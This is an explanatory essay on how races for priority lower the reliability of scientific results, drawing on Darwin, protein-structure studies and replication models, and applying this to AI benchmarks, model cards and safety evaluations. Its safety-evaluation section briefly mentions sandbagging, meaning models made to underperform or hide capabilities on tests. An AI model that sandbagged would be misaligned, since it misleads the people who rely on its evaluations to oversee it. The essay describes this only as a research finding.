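# How races to be first make published AI capability and safety claims less reliable

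## What a priority race is and what makes a claim reliable

Priority, in science, is recognition as the first to publish a result. Scientists have fought over it for centuries. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz quarrelled over which of them had invented calculus, and in the 1980s Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier disputed the discovery of HIV so bitterly that two national governments stepped in to settle the matter. According to *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), credit for new ideas builds the reputation that later brings a scientist funding, promotion and prizes.

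Anyone who takes time to recheck a result risks letting a less careful rival publish first. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice between checking further and publishing sooner when they make claims about what their models can do and how safe they are, often with competitors close behind. Without a fairly strict definition of a race to be first, it is hard to judge whether such races make these claims less reliable, because much of what people call a race in AI is another kind of competition.

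### The priority rule

Credit in science goes, at least in part, to whoever discloses a finding first. Scholars now call this the priority rule. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard account of it in a 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*.

Merton argued that rewarding scientists for being first gives them a reason to work hard on important problems and then share what they find, as Tiokhin and Derex (2019) recount in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*. Later mathematical models partly support this, showing that under some conditions the reward leads scientists to disclose partial results and to spread themselves efficiently across problems. There is also evidence that being first is rewarded. In structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins, Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in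 Science* that teams beaten to publication received 21 percent fewer citations.

Merton also quoted an early complaint about the rule, from Charles Darwin. Zoologists add to a species' name the name of the person who first described it. In his letter *To Hugh Edwin Strickland* of 29 January 1849, Darwin called this custom "the greatest curse to natural History". He was then studying barnacles, and in every genus he had found half a dozen names but no careful description of any species. He blamed vanity, because naturalists could attach their names to an animal for ever with two or three wretched lines, and so wrote no more than that. Darwin enclosed a paper that is now lost, but Strickland, a zoologist who had helped draw up the rules of naming, made an abstract of it. In it Darwin argued that the custom was "a direct premium to hasty work".

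He proposed a milder remedy than his language suggested. He would have kept the rule that the oldest name for a species takes precedence, and replaced only the describer's name with a reference to a standard work that had a good description. Naturalists would then have had to earn their reputations by describing things well.

Strickland's answer helps to explain why priority is so hard to dislodge. Strickland, in *From H. E. Strickland*, 31 January 1849, defended the oldest name because it rests on fact and not on opinion. Somebody described the species in a certain year, and nothing can alter that afterwards. Quality needs a judge, and judges disagree. (Dates can need some judging as well. Darwin had wanted to set the rule aside for some familiar barnacle names that a German naturalist had anticipated. He eventually gave way on two of them, in the belief that the German paper came out in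 1814, although the journal that carried it bears the date 1818 and the competing names appeared in 1817.)

Darwin's complaint is the testimony of one exasperated specialist. It is good evidence that descriptions of barnacles were poor, but his claim that a hurry to be first made them poor was conjecture. In his next letter he remarked that no naturalist had ever taken the trouble to open the shell of any barnacle and describe it scientifically, and people neglect tedious dissection for other reasons too.

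### Three conditions for a priority race

A priority race exists when three things are true at once:

- **Same target.** Two or more parties want the same result, so that when one of them publishes it the others have less left to announce.
- **Overlapping work.** They are working on it during the same period.
- **A larger reward for the first.** The first to announce gains more than the second, even if the second did the work equally well.

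When a rival publishes first, scientists say that the rival has scooped them.

Several other pressures resemble a priority race. Pressure to publish many papers affects researchers just as much when nobody else is interested in their topic. Competition for jobs and grants involves rivals, but they can be working on entirely different problems. Tiokhin and Derex treat it as competition in the general sense, where one person's success lowers another's chances, and they call competition over priority arguably one of the most important forms. In a commercial race, companies compete for customers, who may well prefer the product that arrived second if it is better or cheaper.

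These pressures reinforce one another, since a scientist who has been first to several results will find it easier to get a job. They still need separate names because they have different remedies. For example, some journals now offer scoop protection, a promise to consider a paper even if a rival has just published the same result. This eases the pressure to be first, but it doesn't help a researcher whose department judges people by how many papers they publish.

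Darwin drew up a first sketch of his theory of natural selection in 1842 and a fuller one in 1844, but published neither. In 1856 the geologist Charles Lyell urged him to publish a short version before somebody else published the theory. Darwin replied (*To Charles Lyell*, 3 May 1856) that a fair sketch was impossible because every proposition needed a mass of facts behind it. He wrote that he disliked "the idea of writing for priority" but would be vexed if another person published his doctrines first.

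Two years later Darwin received a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist then working in the Malay archipelago. Their target was plainly the same. In *To Charles Lyell*, 18 June 1858, Darwin observed that Wallace's terms stood as headings of Darwin's own chapters. A week later, in *To Charles Lyell*, 25 June 1858, he added that his 1844 sketch contained everything in Wallace's paper, written out much more fully. Their work overlapped, since Darwin had been preparing a long book on the subject since 1856. He expected all his originality to be "smashed", but thought the book would keep its value because the labour lay in applying the theory. So only part of his expected reward depended on being first, which is probably true of most research.

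Only Darwin seems to have felt that he was racing. Wallace knew that Darwin was preparing a great work on species, and in January 1858 he wrote to a friend that it might save him the trouble of writing more on his own hypothesis. He then sent his manuscript to Darwin, whose priority it threatened, without asking for it to be published. The three conditions can hold without the people involved knowing it, but a race changes how carefully someone works only if that person believes a rival is near. That belief can be mistaken, so someone may rush even when there is no race.

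Friends arranged for papers by Darwin and Wallace to go before the Linnean Society of London in July 1858, and *On the Origin of Species* (Darwin, 1859) followed in November 1859. In it, Darwin named Wallace's paper as his main reason for publishing then, alongside his poor health. He called the book an abstract, judged that the full work needed two or three more years, and warned readers that he could not give his references and that errors had no doubt crept in. Readers therefore got a claim that was harder to check, but the rivalry also ended two decades of waiting, which is the benefit Merton had in mind.

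The definition fits AI less well. Suppose two companies release new models in the same week. Their work certainly overlapped, since building a large model takes months. It is less clear that they had the same target, because each company made its own product, and one announcement does not make the other old news in the way that an earlier published theory of natural selection would have done to Darwin's. The reward for being first is also doubtful, and going second may be an advantage. Customers can move to the later model if it is better, and a company that waits two days can compare its scores with its rival's and choose which comparisons to publish.

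On those facts, the two launches are a commercial race. But if both companies were after a particular first, such as the first model to pass a well-known test or to solve a famous problem, they were in a priority race for it, because only one company can be first and a day's delay can lose it. The definition therefore works better for single claims than for whole launches, since one launch may contain a claim that was at stake in a priority race and a dozen others that were not. A commercial race can also leave less time for checking, but evidence about scientists who race for priority applies to it less directly.

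### Four ways a claim can fail

Reliability is the chance that a published claim holds up when someone else checks it with adequate means. Tiokhin and Derex call reliable results a central aim of science. They point to large replication projects, in which researchers repeat published studies, usually with new data. In several fields, these projects failed to reproduce many of the original results.

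The definition includes "adequate means" because a failed check is weak evidence against a claim if the checker lacked what the check required. To check a barnacle description, Darwin needed specimens and the patience to open them. An outsider checking a claim about an AI model needs access to the model and sometimes a lot of computing power.

Claims can be unreliable in different ways. Suppose a company announces that its new model solves 90 percent of a set of programming problems.

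The claim may be **false**. For example, the program that marked the answers had a bug that counted empty ones as correct, and the model actually solves 40 percent.

The claim may be **exaggerated**. The company ran the test twenty times and published the best run, while a typical run scores 84 percent. The ability is real but weaker than claimed.

A claim may be **too vague to check**. The announcement mentions expert-level programming without naming the problems or giving the number of attempts the model had at each. Darwin met this problem constantly. In his letter *To H. E. Strickland* of 4 February 1849, in the Epsilon collection, he admitted that he could not tell which of two species all earlier writers had meant by one common barnacle name. What they had written was too indefinite to be wrong, so he gave the name to the more common species, which was little better than a guess.

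Or the claim may be **true without showing what the company takes it to show**. The model does solve 90 percent of the problems every time, but its training data already contained the problems and their solutions. The score then measures memory more than skill. Researchers discuss many such cases as problems of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 publications that criticise AI testing, gives the example of tests that use English-language material as if it could represent culture as a whole.

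Running a test again will usually expose a false or exaggerated score, but it will never reveal that a true score has been misinterpreted, because the score will be the same. A bug that one more day of checking would have caught fits well with an announcement rushed by rivalry, but a test that measures the wrong thing can survive years of unhurried use, so finding one is weak evidence that anybody was in a hurry.

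### Benchmarks, model cards and safety evaluations

Most published claims about AI models rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Each task typically pairs an input, such as a question, with the desired output. The tester runs the model on the inputs, and a program compares the model's outputs with the desired ones and computes a single score, often the percentage correct. Researchers call the model with the best score "state of the art". A score is self-reported when the company that made the model runs the test and publishes the result.

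Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as central to the release and marketing of new models. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Benchmarks also help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. Eriksson and colleagues trace many of the faults in benchmarking to commercial and competitive pressure. However, they deliberately selected papers that criticise benchmarks, so their review shows the range of complaints but not how often benchmarks go wrong.

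A model card, or system card, is a document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, its known limits and risks, and the tests the developer ran on it. It serves some of the same purposes as a scientific paper, but the developer is writing about its own product and doesn't need a journal to accept the card before publishing it. The card may be outside readers' only account of tests that nobody else has run.

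A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a user make a weapon or break into a computer network, or tends to do something dangerous, such as deceiving the people it works for when it has the chance. Some safety evaluations are benchmarks with automatic scoring. In others, called red teaming, people try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. Safety scores can be misread, like any others. Eriksson and colleagues cite research in which safety benchmark scores correlated closely with models' general ability, so a company could present a model that was only more capable as a safer one.

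A capability claim says that a model can do something, and one properly checked success is enough to establish it, though not how often the model succeeds. A safety claim often says that a model cannot or will not do something, which no single test can establish. If testers try for a week to get dangerous help from a model and fail, the model may be unable to give it, or the testers may have needed more time. The model may also have been made to hide what it can do. Eriksson and colleagues point to work showing that developers can program a model to underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

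Lost testing time therefore affects capability and safety claims differently. If a company stops a capability test early, it may publish a lower score than its model could have reached, so it has a strong reason to keep testing. Stopping a safety test early may leave a danger undiscovered, which makes the company's report more reassuring than it would have been after another week's work.

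## Rushed work in competitive projects: the evidence from protein structures

In most sciences, it is hard to tell afterwards whether researchers rushed a paper. Journals rarely record how long a project took, and specialists disagree about the quality of the work. Research on protein structures is an exception, and the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have used its records to test whether competition for priority lowers quality. Their article *Race to the Bottom* (2025), in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, is the research behind the SIEPR policy brief of the same name. The article starts from a mathematical model of a scientist deciding when to stop working and publish.

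### The decision to stop

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists work on the same problem, and neither can see how far the other has got. The work has two stages.

First, a scientist has an idea and decides how much to invest in getting it started. In structural biology, this could mean months of trying to grow a crystal. A larger investment I raises the probability g(I) that the project starts, but each extra dollar raises it by less.

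If the project starts, she decides how long to work on it before publishing, a time denoted m. Quality, Q(m), rises with m, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a maximum of 1. Projects also differ in their potential, P, which is what the result would be worth if she did the work perfectly, so the finished project is worth P × Q(m). The first to finish receives θ₁ times that value, and the second receives θ₂ times it, where θ₂ is smaller than θ₁ but not necessarily zero.

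Let π be her chance of finishing first, and r the rate at which she discounts rewards that arrive later. She chooses the m that maximises

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

Working longer raises Q(m). It also delays the reward, which shrinks the first term, and gives the rival more time to finish, which lowers π.

A scientist without a rival would stop once the proportional growth in quality, Q′(m)/Q(m), had fallen to r. With a possible rival, as the article's online appendix shows, she stops earlier, at the point where

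Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(θ₁ − θ₂) / (Δ[2θ₁ − g(θ₁ − θ₂)])

Here g is the probability that the rival's project also got under way, and Δ is the longest gap she thinks possible between their starting dates. The added term is her expected loss from waiting a little longer, since the rival might finish first. It is large if a rival is likely, if the two probably started close together, or if the first finisher gets a much larger reward than the second. If both finishers got the same reward, the term would be zero, and she would take as long as a scientist with no rival.

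Hill and Stein derive three propositions from this:

1. When a rival becomes more likely, scientists spend less time on a project and its quality falls.
2. Projects with higher potential attract more investment, so they are more likely to have rivals.
3. Projects with higher potential are therefore finished sooner, and their quality is lower.

The third proposition implies that scientists do their most hurried work on the questions they consider most important. The potential P does not appear in the stopping condition, so high potential makes a scientist hurry only because it attracts competitors.

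### An illustration with numbers

A simpler version of the problem shows how large the effect could be. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Hill and Stein's data.

Suppose that Q = 1 − exp(−m/6), with m in months. Six months of work then gives a quality of 0.63, and a year gives 0.86. Each month there is a constant risk k that a rival publishes first, in which case the scientist gets nothing. She doesn't mind waiting for her reward, so r is zero. Her chance of still being first after m months is exp(−km), and she maximises exp(−km) × Q. It pays to continue for as long as the proportional gain in quality from a little more work exceeds the risk k. At the best stopping point, quality is

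Q = (1/6) / (1/6 + k)

At a risk of 2 percent a month (k = 0.02), she should publish after about 13 months, with a quality of 0.89. At 10 percent a month (k = 0.10), she should publish after about 6 months, with a quality of 0.63.

In the second case, she has good reason to finish sooner. If she took the full 13 months despite the higher risk, her chance of still being first would be 26 percent instead of 56 percent, and her expected reward would be about a third lower. The people who use her result would have preferred her to wait, but they don't decide who gets the credit.

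### What the Protein Data Bank records

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Most structural biologists work out the shape by X-ray crystallography. They grow crystals of the protein, often the slowest step, and fire X-rays at them. Then they build a model of where the atoms are and adjust it until it fits the pattern of scattered X-rays well enough. Extra time can improve both the crystal and the model.

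Journals require these scientists to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, before a paper comes out. For Hill and Stein, the archive's great advantage is that it scores how well scientists did the work, separately from how interesting the protein is. They combined three of its measures into one index:

- **Resolution** is the fineness of detail in the X-ray data, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Smaller numbers are better.
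- **R-free** measures how badly the model fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientist set aside and did not use to build it.
- **Ramachandran outliers** are places where the protein's backbone bends at an angle that real proteins seldom adopt. They usually indicate a mistake in the model.

The archive calculates or checks these figures itself, so a team cannot flatter its own structure.

Scientists also report when they collected their X-ray data, and the archive records when they deposited the structure and when it became public. Until its release, a deposit is secret, even from journal editors. Hill and Stein could therefore identify a priority race wherever two teams had deposited structures of the same protein, or very similar ones, before either structure became public.

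Potential was harder to measure, so the study predicted how often other papers would cite each structure, using only facts scientists could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions account for only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank, so they are a rough guide to importance.

The sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind, including 16,215 from ordinary university and company laboratories. Hill and Stein compared structures from these laboratories at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60 percent more likely to be in a priority race (roughly 10 percent against 6 percent). Their teams took over two months less to go from X-ray data to deposit, which typically takes about 22 months. The high-potential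 structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

A low-quality structure in this sense can still be right about a protein's overall shape while having some atoms in the wrong place. That may be accurate enough for a biologist who wants to know roughly how the protein works, but designing a drug to fit the protein requires more accuracy. A common rule of thumb for drug design is a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or less. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories do not meet the resolution threshold, and about 45 percent do not meet the R-free threshold.

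### Are important proteins simply harder?

Important proteins may be bigger or floppier than others, in which case their structures would be worse even if nobody hurried. Hill and Stein adjusted for size, using molecular weight and the numbers of atoms and amino acids. This tripled the share of the variation in quality that their statistical model could explain, but it weakened the link between potential and quality by only about 10 percent. The link also held among projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins can't fully explain it.

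Size is not the only thing that makes a protein difficult, since a single amino acid can decide whether it forms good crystals. Hill and Stein therefore looked at the structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups that solve a wide variety of protein structures and make them available. The consortia write papers on only a fifth of their structures, while other laboratories do so for more than four fifths, so the consortia have much less to gain from being first. A difficult protein should be just as difficult for them, so if difficulty explained the whole pattern, the quality of their structures would fall as steeply with rising potential as it does for other laboratories.

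As proteins' potential increased, the quality of structures fell less steeply at the consortia than at other laboratories. The two groups produced structures of similar quality for low-potential proteins, but a gap opened as potential rose. Hill and Stein attribute this gap to competition, which they estimate lowered the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months.

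The consortia's structures also got worse as potential rose, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hill and Stein think the consortia may also care somewhat about priority, and important proteins may be harder in ways that size does not measure. They call 0.4 a conservative lower bound. It is a safer estimate of competition's effect than 0.7.

The evidence on time is weaker than the evidence on quality. The consortia typically deposited a structure about a year sooner than other laboratories, with no visible loss of quality, largely because they seldom stopped to write a paper. Much of the measured time was therefore spent writing. The measured time also starts only when a scientist collects X-ray data, so it leaves out the months spent improving the crystal. Hill and Stein say they interpret the results on time more cautiously for that reason.

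Structures that were in a priority race were only 0.018 standard deviations worse than the rest, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that the list of late-stage races is a poor guide to who feared being beaten. They instead compared human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses, and they are slightly smaller, so they ought to be no harder to solve. Teams finished the human structures about two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.2 standard deviations lower. But this is evidence about competition only if human proteins differ in quality for no other reason, which is hard to establish. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the case rests on proteins that were likely to attract rivals, not on observed races.

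### The dispute over leading journals

Crystallographers had argued about a similar pattern long before economists studied it. In 2007 Eric Brown and S. Ramaswamy reported that structures in the most prestigious journals tended to be worse than those in specialist ones. The explanations they offered included competition and the possibility that reviewers for general journals may be less able to judge a structure. Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, argues that the difficulty of the structures cannot explain the result, because Brown and Ramaswamy had already allowed for it in their calculation.

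Read and Kleywegt (2009), in *Case-controlled structure validation*, came to a different conclusion. They objected that Brown and Ramaswamy's calculation assumed that quality changes linearly with factors such as resolution, when the real relationship is curved. Read and Kleywegt instead paired each structure from five leading journals with one published elsewhere that had a similar resolution, size and date. Before the pairing, the average R-free was 0.259 in the leading journals and 0.240 in the others. The paired structures from other journals averaged 0.253, so pairing removed about two thirds of the gap. Structural genomics structures also looked much like their pairs.

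The disagreement is largely about whether to compare structures only with others of the same resolution. A scientist in a hurry may settle for a poor crystal, which gives poor resolution. Comparing her structure with another of equally poor resolution hides this effect of rushing. But if important proteins form poor crystals no matter who grows them, the poor resolution isn't the scientist's fault, and it is right to match structures by resolution.

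Hill and Stein count resolution as part of quality because scientists can improve it with more work. Their comparison with the consortia partly supports this, since the consortia also worked on important proteins but their resolution suffered less. Read and Kleywegt's result may be quite consistent with Hill and Stein's. It suggests that teams publishing in leading journals built models nearly as good as their data allowed. If those teams rushed, they probably did so earlier, while growing crystals, and the archive has no dates for that stage.

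### The survey experiment

Archive records cannot show what the same scientist would have done with the same project and no rival, so Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment in May 2023 to get closer to an answer. They emailed nearly 100,000 scientists in structural biology and nine other fields, and 8,237 answered all the experimental questions. They also separately analysed the 309 complete responses from structural biologists who had used the archive.

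Participants imagined having some preliminary results and were randomly assigned to read that the project would probably reach either a top journal or a medium-impact one. Among the 309, those who read the top-journal version put the chance of a competing team at 72 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for those who read the medium-impact version.

Another question varied the likelihood of a rival. Respondents expected to take 17 months to finish if they read that a rival was unlikely (a chance below 10 percent), but 11 months if they read that one was almost certain (above 90 percent). They also said which of six checks they would carry out before submitting the paper, and their average score was 3.4 percent lower when a rival was almost certain. According to the online appendix, the clearest drop was in additional supporting experiments. Scientists also said they would proofread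 less. The drop in plans to repeat the main experiment could have been due to chance, and there was no clear effect on reviewing the code, the analysis or the literature.

The versions were assigned at random, so the difficulty of the proteins cannot explain these answers. But the answers are about intentions, fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied, and few scientists like to admit that they would skip a check. The effect on time is also far larger than the effect on checks. Perhaps scientists in a race mostly cut the least important work, or perhaps the options of yes, maybe and no are too crude to capture a check done badly.

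Respondents in the other fields gave similar answers. Competition shortened the expected time in every field and reduced the checks in most. But importance raised the expected competition much more in structural biology than elsewhere, so Hill and Stein conclude that the link between importance and poor quality is probably weaker in other fields. They say their argument applies to a field only if scientists agree on which projects are promising, scientists lose something by finishing second, and quality comes more from steady effort than from lucky breakthroughs.

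### Doing the work twice

Rushing may do little harm if other people can easily repair the result. Hill and Stein give the example of the ornithologist Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of more than 5,000 egg proteins from over 700 bird species. If he had feared a rival and published a year earlier with half the species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work.

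Improving on a rushed protein structure means starting over. Suppose a scientist would need a year of careful work to reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms, but she publishes after six months at a coarser 3.0. Anyone who wants 2.5 needs a new crystal and new X-ray data, which takes the whole year. The field has then spent a year and a half on a result that one year of work could have produced.

Later teams recover most of the quality lost to competition. When Hill and Stein replaced each original structure with the best version deposited since, about 75 percent of the loss disappeared. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1. Until an improved version appeared, people who relied on the structure had only the poorer original.

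They estimated the cost by multiplying the number of repeat structures by the price of solving one, about $120,000. The strictest count includes only repeats that improved fully on the original, and gives 18,963 structures at a cost of $2.3 billion since 1971. The loosest count includes all 54,816 repeats and gives $6.6 billion. Allowing for cheaper or more expensive structures widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. By comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

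Hill and Stein consider the range conservative because it leaves out the cost of delay, but the upper end may be too high. Laboratories sometimes solve a known protein again to see it attached to a different molecule, which they would want to do however good the first structure was. Methods also improve. Read and Kleywegt found that newer structures were better than older ones of the same size and resolution, so some of the later improvement would have come even if the first structures had not been rushed. Hill and Stein intend the estimate to show that the waste could run to billions of dollars, and that is probably the best way to read it.

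### What losing a race costs

How much a scientist should hurry depends on how much they would lose by finishing second. Many theorists have assumed that the winner takes everything. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measured the loss with the same archive. They found 1,611 priority races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. The archive releases every structure after a year even if no paper appears, so the data include scooped teams that gave up.

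In one race, two teams sought the structure of an enzyme, P450cam, attached to its partner protein. A team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before the Leiden team. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The two structures were essentially the same. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received about 30 percent more citations over the next five years than Leiden's, which appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology*.

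Across all the races, being scooped lowered a team's chance of publishing by 2.6 percentage points, from 88 percent, and made its paper 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners, but still collected 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. Winning and losing structures were almost equal in quality, so better work alone does not explain the gap. Most of the citation gap came from differences in where the papers were published, and it shrank to about 5 percent between papers in the same journal. Papers released within a month of each other did equally well, while those released eight months after the winner lost about half their citations.

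Some teams were scooped earlier, after collecting their data but before depositing a structure. With the race already lost, they usually worked more slowly and thoroughly. They took over a year longer to go from collecting data to releasing the structure than teams scooped after depositing, and they tended to add further structures and say more about what the protein does.

Structural biologists expect losing a race to publish first to be much worse than it is. Hill and Stein asked 915 of them about a hypothetical race and compared their answers with actual outcomes in the archive of protein structures.

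| | Scientists' estimate | Archive data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first between submission and publication | 25% | 3% |
| Chance that a scooped team still publishes | 66% | 85% |
| Citations a scooped paper loses compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

About one in ten invitees took part, and those most worried about being scooped may have been more likely to respond, but the gaps are still wide.

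To see how much such a mistake could matter, we can change the earlier illustration so that the loser keeps part of the reward, while the monthly risk stays at 10 percent. A scientist who believes that losing would take away 59 percent of the reward should publish after about 11 months, with a quality of 0.84. If she knew that it would take away 21 percent, she should work for about 28 months and reach 0.99. Some of the hurry in science may therefore come from an exaggerated fear of losing, which better information could reduce.

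Scooped scientists also received 17 percent fewer citations to their other work over the following five years. The loss was 32 percent for those who had published their first paper no more than seven years before the race, so a junior researcher has more reason to hurry than the professor who runs the laboratory.

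## Small samples and early positive results: competition and failed replications

A rushed protein structure is usually an imprecise description of something real. Rushing can do more damage in fields that look for effects, such as whether a teaching method raises marks, because a researcher may report an effect that doesn't exist. Competition could lead to more of these false reports in two ways. Rivals may each collect less evidence than they would have collected alone. Or so many careful teams may test the same idea that one gets a positive result by luck and publishes it.

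### What a small sample does to a result

Suppose a teaching method raises marks by 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation here is the typical spread of gains between students). A researcher tries it on some students and calculates their average gain. Chance alone would produce some gain or loss, so by convention she reports an effect only if a result that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the method had no effect. Researchers call such a result statistically significant, or positive. The 5 percent is the false positive rate, α. The study's power, 1 − β, is its chance of detecting a real effect, where β is the chance of missing it.

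Her power is about 85 percent with 100 students and about 32 percent with 25. The false positive rate is 5 percent either way, so false positives make up a larger share of the positive results from small samples. If one in eleven of the ideas researchers test is true, 63 percent of their positive results will be true with samples of 100, but only 39 percent with samples of 25.

Small samples also inflate positive results. With 25 students, the average gain must exceed about 0.39 standard deviations to count as significant. The true gain is 0.3, so any positive result she publishes will overstate it by at least 30 percent, even if she reports it honestly.

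### A simulation of scientists who copy success

In a race, the sample of 25 is attractive because it takes a quarter of the time. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021), by Leonid Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan, examines the consequences using an agent-based model, a computer program in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules and affect one another. The simulated scientists inherit their way of doing research, whereas the scientist in Hill and Stein's model works out the best moment to stop.

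Each scientist inherits a strategy, and its most important part is a sample size. A larger sample gives more statistical power but takes longer to collect, so a rival may publish on the same question first. The first to publish earns more than those who follow. Each new generation of scientists then tends to copy the strategies of the most successful scientists in the previous one.

In an invented example where most scientists collect 100 observations, one who collects 80 will usually publish first and earn more, so the next generation copies her. Once 80 is normal, anyone who collects 60 has the advantage. Samples stop shrinking only when they are so small that the extra speed no longer makes up for the lower chance of finding anything. In a commentary on the project, *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, Tiokhin reports that rewarding scientists for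 publishing first lowered the quality of research in the simulation, and that more intense competition lowered it further.

This process doesn't require anyone to cut corners knowingly. A real scientist might believe that 25 students are enough because her successful supervisor always used 25.

The team first sent the paper to the journal *PLOS Biology*, where one reviewer objected, "None of the results surprise, given how the ABM was constructed." (ABM stands for agent-based model.) The results follow mostly from three assumptions: data take time to collect, the first to publish earns more, and a publication earns the same reward whatever the statistical power of the study behind it. Given these assumptions, small samples are predictable without running the program.

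Morgan has described the method in a way that sounds like an answer. In Arizona State University's *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021), he said that the researchers did not have to specify how scientists behave, because they only rewarded success and let selection find the behaviour that it favoured. But the reviewer's complaint was about the rewards, and the researchers did specify those. On the main result, the objection is largely right. (The simulation did surprise its makers about the effect of rewarding negative results, which matters for reform.)

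The simulation's result is unsurprising, but it confirms that the argument is consistent and doesn't require researchers to be dishonest or even very aware of the race. It doesn't measure how far real journals reward speed over sample size. If reviewers in some field routinely reject small studies, the third assumption fails there and samples won't necessarily shrink.

Tiokhin adds that none of the journals' reviewers checked the program's code. The team paid outsiders to do so.

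### The tile game

Tiokhin and Derex had already tested whether real people settle for less evidence when they have a rival. They recruited students at Arizona State University to play a computer game and analysed results from 260 of them. The journal had accepted their design, predictions and statistical tests before the main experiment began, so they could not choose a more favourable analysis after seeing the results.

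Each player saw a grid of 25 black tiles. Every tile hid either yellow or blue, and the player had to guess which colour was in the majority. Clicking a tile revealed its colour. A player could guess at any time and then move on to a new grid. A right guess earned a point, worth 15 cents, and a wrong one lost a point. Revealing more tiles made a guess more likely to be right. A player who had revealed seven tiles, six of them yellow, could guess yellow with about an 88 percent chance of being right.

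Each player took part in one of four versions of the game:

- **No rival, free tiles.** Players had 20 minutes to solve as many grids as they could, and could open one tile a second.
- **Rival, free tiles.** Each player competed against the recorded performance of an earlier player who had had no rival. If the earlier player had guessed a grid correctly and sooner, the new player scored nothing for it.
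- **No rival, earned tiles.** Players had to solve an arithmetic problem before they could open each tile.
- **Rival, earned tiles.** Players had both a recorded rival and the arithmetic.

When tiles were free, players with a rival opened 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than players without one (plausible range 2.4 to 5.0). When players had to earn their tiles, the difference was 3.1 (range 1.9 to 4.5). In both cases, having a rival reduced the chance of a correct guess by about 7 percentage points.

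The arithmetic problems tested whether competition makes people work harder, which could let them beat a rival by solving the problems faster without losing accuracy. Players with a rival were only 0.02 seconds faster per problem on average, and the plausible range ran from 0.40 seconds faster to 0.35 seconds slower. Tiokhin and Derex had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.33 seconds as practically zero. Because the range extended slightly beyond that in both directions, they called the result inconclusive.

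Earlier experiments found that competition raises effort, including in arithmetic. Tiokhin and Derex cautiously suggest that their players had an easier way to win: guessing sooner. In the earlier experiments, people could usually win only by working harder. If this explanation is right, competition harms quality most where quality is the easiest thing to sacrifice.

The drop in tiles is more striking because only the players without a rival were working against a clock. Each tile took time that they could have spent on another grid. Players with a rival had a fixed set of grids and no time limit, so under the scoring rules their only reason to hurry was the rival.

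The game differs from research in ways that could bias its result in either direction. The rival was a recording, so two players could not drive each other to smaller and smaller samples, as the simulated scientists did. Players also couldn't abandon a grid that a rival was about to solve, whereas scientists can switch to a less crowded question. Each grid was separate from the last, while a scientist who builds on her own mistake will suffer for it later, which might make real scientists more careful than the players. But the penalty for a wrong guess was as large as the reward for a right one, and it came immediately and every time. A scientist who publishes a false result may never be penalized, because no one tries to replicate most published psychology studies. The experiment is good evidence that a race can make people settle for less evidence, but the figure of 7 points applies only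 to the game.

### Ten careful teams and one positive result

Competition can also fill a field with false claims when nobody reduces their sample at all. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the case in which n teams independently test the same idea:

PPV = R(1 − β^n) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)^n − Rβ^n)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive claims that are true. R is the number of true ideas for each false idea that the field tests. The numerator is the number of true ideas for which at least one team gets a positive result. The denominator is that number plus the number of false ideas for which at least one team gets a positive result by luck.

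In a hypothetical field with 1,100 ideas, 100 are true and 1,000 are false, so the ratio of true to false ideas, R, is 0.1. Every team's tests have a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, which would count as good practice in many fields.

| Teams testing each idea | True ideas with a positive result | False ideas with a positive result | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
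| 1 | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| 2 | 96 | 98 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 226 | 31% |
| 10 | 100 | 401 | 20% |

When more teams test the same ideas, they find few additional true ones, because a single competent team already detects most of them. But each extra team has a 5 percent chance of getting a positive result by luck for any given false idea, so after ten teams about 40 percent of the false ideas have had at least one.

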